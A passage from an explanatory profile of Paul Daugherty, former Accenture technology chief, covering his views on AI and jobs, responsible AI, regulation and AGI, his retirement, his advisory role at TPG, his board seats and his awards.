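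In 2018, Daugherty called himself "cautiously optimistic" about jobs. The United States then had about 6.5 million unemployed people and just over 6 million vacancies, so he thought the problem was workers' skills rather than a shortage of jobs. He accepted that AI might automate some occupations almost completely. He worried most about the speed of change. He expected more in the next five years than in the previous 30, which would leave workers little time to retrain.

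To show that employers were unprepared, Daugherty cited survey results in which two thirds of executives said their workforce was not ready for AI, but only 3% planned to expand training as a result. He called the gap "unacceptable". The 3% counts only planned increases, so it may leave out companies that already trained their staff heavily. Accenture itself was spending $1 billion a year on training.

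Daugherty's five-year forecast was partly right. He expected people to talk to their devices instead of typing, but ChatGPT, which changed office work in those years, at first required users to type. He was closer on call centres, predicting that software would answer some calls and coach the staff who took the others.

By December 2023 he was more direct about job losses. At a Fortune conference sponsored by Accenture, he said there would be "some consolidation" because companies would need fewer people for the same tasks (Robison, 2023, *Accenture CTO says 'there will be some consolidation' of jobs*). He was most concerned about workers who did not use generative AI. He advised companies to invest more in people than in technology, because they would not be able to hire an already prepared workforce.

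In their 2024 article, Daugherty and Wilson estimated that generative AI could augment, automate or reinvent more than 40% of US work activity. A year later, Daugherty told CXOTalk that this was too low and put the share of working hours above 50%. The figure doesn't measure job losses, because it combines tasks that AI would take over with tasks it would help people do. It also describes potential rather than actual use. He estimated that only about 15% of organisations had made significant progress in using AI on a large scale, and about half were still experimenting.

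He expected physical work to resist automation longest. But in the same interview, he predicted a robotics breakthrough, perhaps bigger than ChatGPT, within about two to five years, which could soon put physical jobs at risk.

### Responsible AI and regulation

By responsible AI, Daugherty means the rules a company sets for its own use of the technology. In 2018 he listed four principles:

- **Accountability:** people stay answerable for decisions.
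- **Transparency:** the company knows when it needs to be able to explain a result.
- **Fairness:** the company checks for biased data.
- **Honesty:** a self-driving car, for example, keeps to the speed limit even if it can tell that no police are nearby.

He argued that companies with better practices would win business, because customers would have to trust a company before giving it their genetic or health data. He said the research for the book had found some evidence of higher returns at such companies, but gave no figures.

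In 2025 Daugherty estimated that fewer than 20% of companies practised responsible AI properly, and thought even that was generous. He said most had principles, but few had built them into their software development or kept track of the risks of each use. He had been making the case for about eight years, at first with "0% listening", and still maintained that trust would bring a competitive advantage. He has not published evidence that would show whether most companies are missing an opportunity or the advantage is smaller than he thinks.

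Daugherty has become more open to regulating AI. In 2018 he thought it was "too early to regulate AI", since nobody knew how to define it for legal purposes without impeding progress. He preferred guidance, and praised the US Food and Drug Administration for telling companies how it thought they should use AI. By 2025 he wanted "balanced" government regulation that encouraged innovation and prevented real harms such as deepfakes, but he did not say which laws would do both.

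### Artificial general intelligence

Daugherty has been consistently sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. In 2018 he pointed out that the program that beat the world's best Go player could not play tic-tac-toe. Machine learning found patterns in data, he said, but general intelligence would also need contextual reasoning and symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit concepts and rules. He expected the necessary breakthroughs to be still some way off.

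In September 2025 he still thought AGI was "far, far, far" away and that large language models would have to be combined with symbolic methods. But he now described AGI as AI that could exceed anything a human can do, which is more demanding than his 2018 definition of a human-like ability to generalise across fields.

By the 2018 definition, AI has come much further than Daugherty expected. A single model can now play tic-tac-toe, write software and, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, advise doctors on cases from ten medical specialties. Agents carried out the 2026 review of human–AI experiments, screening more than 15,000 records and extracting the statistics from hundreds of papers. Developers achieved this breadth mostly by extending the learning methods that he thought would not be enough. His argument holds up better on reliability, because every model that Wu and colleagues tested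 gave worse advice when they changed irrelevant details of a case.

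## How did he leave Accenture, and what outside roles has he held?

Daugherty handed Accenture's technology business to Karthik Narain on 1 September 2023 and became chief technology and innovation officer. He retired on 31 August 2024, after 38 years at the company. He has since become an adviser to TPG, a private equity firm, and a director of Databook, a software company. He also invests in start-ups and sits on several non-profit and university boards.

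### The two handovers

Accenture announced the first handover in August 2023, along with new heads of its North American business, operations and sales. Narain had joined the company in 2015 and was leading its cloud, data and AI work. In the announcement, which Consulting Magazine reprinted, Accenture said it wanted to move even faster to take advantage of rapid changes in technology, including generative AI, and to speed up innovation for clients. Chief executive Julie Sweet praised Daugherty's relationships across the industry and said he would have an immense impact by focusing on "the future waves of growth". He kept his seat on the Global Management Committee.

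Accenture announced Daugherty's retirement in June 2024, and this time it split his job between two executives. Narain became CTO and kept his existing post, giving him the same two titles Daugherty had held until 2023. Bhaskar Ghosh, the chief strategy officer and Daugherty's predecessor as head of technology services, took over innovation. Both changes took effect on 1 September 2024, according to CIMdata's *Accenture Announces Leadership Appointments* (2024).

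The company gave no separate reason for Daugherty's retirement. It said the new leaders had been helping to advance its strategy of reinventing companies "in the age of AI" and would support long-term growth. Accenture announced at the same time that three other senior executives were leaving their posts. Chief financial officer KC McClure and head of human resources Ellyn Shook were each retiring after 36 years, and Jean-Marc Ollagnier was moving from chief executive to chair of the Europe, Middle East and Africa region. Sweet thanked all four for, among other things, helping to prepare the next generation of leaders.

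Narain did not stay long. In June 2025, Accenture announced that he was leaving and appointed Rajendra Prasad in his place.

Daugherty continued to work for the company as a part-time senior technology advisor, as the trade news site GovCon Wire also reported at the time. In September 2025 he told CXOTalk that he was still advising Accenture and doing "some work there". It is unclear whether he still does. His biography on the World Economic Forum's website calls him a senior technology advisor, but it leaves out TPG and so probably dates from the first half of 2025. His biographies from April and July 2026 describe him only as retired from Accenture.

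### Advising TPG

A private equity firm raises money from investors such as pension funds and uses it to buy companies or large stakes in them. It tries to make the companies more valuable, then sells them and keeps part of the profit. TPG had about $260 billion in assets in September 2025, according to Daugherty. TPG buys whole companies, invests in younger growing ones, lends money, and runs property and climate funds.

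TPG welcomed Daugherty as its AI Advisory Chair in a July 2025 newsletter. He probably started between January and July of that year, since Databook did not mention TPG when it announced his appointment in January. Some introductions call him TPG's "Chief AI Advisor", which appears to be the same job. He still held it in July 2026, according to his CXOTalk biography.

TPG said Daugherty would help it expand the use of AI in choosing investments, improving the companies it owns, and running the firm itself. He told CXOTalk that he works on the overall strategy and investment themes, helps with new deals, and brings in other people who know about AI. Neither he nor TPG has said that he has a vote on investments.

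Asked how AI changes the way an investor judges a company, he set out five possible effects on a technology business:

| Effect of AI | Daugherty's example |
|---|---|
| None | He gave no example and thought this was rare |
| It improves the existing product | Workday, which sells personnel and finance software |
| It becomes more important than the product | GitHub, where programmers store and share code |
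| It turns the product into a cheap commodity | Klarna, a payments company, in its dealings with software suppliers |
| It removes the need for the product | Chegg, a study-help company that lost users to chatbots |

He added that an investor has to ask where a company falls now and where it will fall in a few years. This matters a great deal in private equity, because the firm will eventually have to find a buyer. A software company that looks safe in the second row may be in the fourth by then. The scheme sorts companies, but he gave no method for predicting which will move.

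TPG already asks a similar question. Peter Munzig, a TPG executive, said in the firm's December 2025 newsletter that its standard investment committee template covers how AI may affect a company's business model over time. The firm also chose four AI themes that year: infrastructure, software for particular industries, security, and "services transformation". The last is closest to Daugherty's work at Accenture. TPG looks for service companies whose costs it can cut sharply with AI, so they can lower their prices and win customers from rivals.

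Lyric, a TPG company, is an example of what the firm hopes to gain from AI. Its information helps determine how much to pay for medical procedures, so it has to keep up with many regulations and policies. According to Brian Goffman of TPG, Lyric used to process about one policy a week and now processes ten a day with AI models, at the same quality or better. That would be a fifty-fold increase, assuming a five-day week. Goffman did not explain how Lyric measured quality, and he did not credit Daugherty with the project.

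TPG also owns stakes in the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to PE Hub's *TPG*. In 2026 it joined OpenAI and two other investment firms, Bain Capital and Brookfield, in launching OpenAI Deployment Co, a $4 billion venture to get businesses to adopt AI faster. Private Equity Wire reported that companies owned by the investors would get access to OpenAI's technology, and that about 150 of its engineers would be available to work inside some of them.

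Daugherty therefore advises a firm that can profit both from selling AI and from using it, which is relevant when he speaks for TPG about the size of the market. In the December newsletter he said AI could add $10 trillion to the world's output. He acknowledged that there were many projections and said this was the one he used, but did not say who had made it or how many years it covered.

### Start-ups and company boards

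Daugherty also invests his own money in start-ups as an angel investor. The World Economic Forum biography lists 18 start-ups that he has invested in or advised, but doesn't specify which he did for each or how much he invested. They include Poolside, which develops AI models for writing software, and Workhelix, which helps companies work out which tasks AI could do. A few work in other fields, such as Strangeworks in quantum computing and Hubble Network in satellite communications. The list probably includes both small investments and informal advice, and some of the companies may since have closed or been sold.

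He seems to enjoy this work. He told CXOTalk that he had taken up the guitar as a retirement project but that "all this exciting technology stuff" was taking time away from it. Start-ups were pitching him products to help him learn music faster.

His clearest formal position at a start-up is on the board of Databook, which appointed him a director in January 2025. Unlike an adviser, a director oversees the managers and has legal duties to the company. Databook, based in Palo Alto, California, sells AI software to corporate sales teams. Before a salesperson approaches a large customer, the software analyses that customer's finances, priorities and competitors and drafts a tailored pitch. Databook lists Microsoft, Salesforce and Databricks among its clients. It says that leading sales teams close deals 2.5 times as large with its help, but did not say what it was comparing them with.

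Daugherty said he had been "a supporter from the start" of Databook, and its chief executive, Anand Shah, said the two had worked together for more than ten years. Databook's announcement credited Daugherty with launching Accenture's first cloud, software-as-a-service, big data and open source businesses, but his earlier biographies described him as the founder of only the cloud business. His biographies still listed the Databook seat in April and July 2026.

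The same two biographies list Evolver, another Palo Alto company, which uses AI to improve companies' operations, finance and compliance with laws and regulations. It started in 2024 and has 52 employees, according to Built In's *Evolver (evolver.ai)*, a profile on a technology jobs site. Daugherty probably joined between early 2025 and April 2026, because the World Economic Forum biography does not mention Evolver. The two biographies put Evolver in the same list of "boards" as university bodies that only give advice, so he may be an adviser there and not a director.

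Daugherty's longest service on a company board was at Avanade, Accenture's joint venture with Microsoft, which he chaired while at Accenture. Databook's announcement described that role in the past tense, so he had probably left it by January 2025.

### Non-profit and academic roles

Daugherty's biographies rarely distinguish boards that govern an organisation from those that advise it. A governing board can usually hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the budget. An advisory board at a university department or research centre doesn't have these powers, because the university's trustees or regents hold them.

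| Organisation | Purpose | Type of board | What is known of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls Who Code | Education | Governing | Joined by early 2018, left by January 2025 |
| University of Michigan computer science | Education | Almost certainly advisory | Joined by August 2024, still listed in July 2026 |
| Computer History Museum | History | Probably governing | Joined by August 2024, still listed in July 2026 |
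| Block Center, Carnegie Mellon University | Research | Almost certainly advisory | Probably joined by mid-2025, still listed in July 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | Research | Advisory | A member in April 2026 |
| American Society for AI | Professional network | Governing | Elected in December 2024 for two years |

Girls Who Code, which works to bring more women into computing, is the best documented of Daugherty's long commitments. According to a Conference Board biography from his last year at Accenture, he had served on the Girls Who Code board of directors for more than six years. Databook put the total at more than seven.

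Daugherty's biographies still list him as a board member of the Computer History Museum in California. The museum's profile of him still gives his old Accenture title and does not mention a position at the museum. His name is missing from the museum's list of former trustees, *Board of Trustees Alumni*, which is consistent with his still being on the board but is weak evidence by itself.

Two of the academic bodies study subjects related to his books. The Block Center at Carnegie Mellon studies how technology affects society, including people's jobs. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) does research and teaches students, policymakers and executives. It lists him as a member of its Advisory Council. His other biographies omit this role, so it may be recent.

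The American Society for AI is a non-profit network that brings influential people together at private events and promotes American leadership in AI. It is separate from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a much older scientific society that runs one of the field's main research conferences. Members of the network elected Daugherty to its board at a meeting in a hotel in Sonoma, California, according to American Society for AI's *American Society for Artificial Intelligence (ASFAI) Announces Newly Elected 2025 Board* (2024). They also elected four others, including a venture investor and a comedian who makes work with AI. The two-year term is due to end around December 2026.

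### Awards

In 2019, a year after *Human + Machine* came out, Daugherty received the Award for Ethical Leadership from FASPE, the Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics. FASPE teaches ethics to people entering professions such as law, medicine and business by examining what their predecessors did in Nazi Germany. The Conference Board says the award recognised his work on applying ethical principles to AI.

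Science Foundation Ireland, then the Irish government's main funder of scientific research, gave him its St. Patrick's Day Science Medal for Industry in 2023. That September he began directing The Dock, an Accenture centre in Ireland. Later biographies attribute the medal to his work in AI and also mention a "Guy Who Gets It" award from the Institute for Women's Leadership, for helping women become leaders in the industry, but give no year for it.

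Daugherty's biographies differ on whether he won an award from Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers and gives awards every two years. The Conference Board biography lists a nomination in 2023, while the World Economic Forum and CXOTalk biographies list him as the winner of the "Digital Leadership award" that year. Both could be true if Accenture wrote the earlier Conference Board text before Thinkers50 announced the winners in November. But the two later biographies share whole sentences, so they count as one source for the win, and the nomination is the safer claim.
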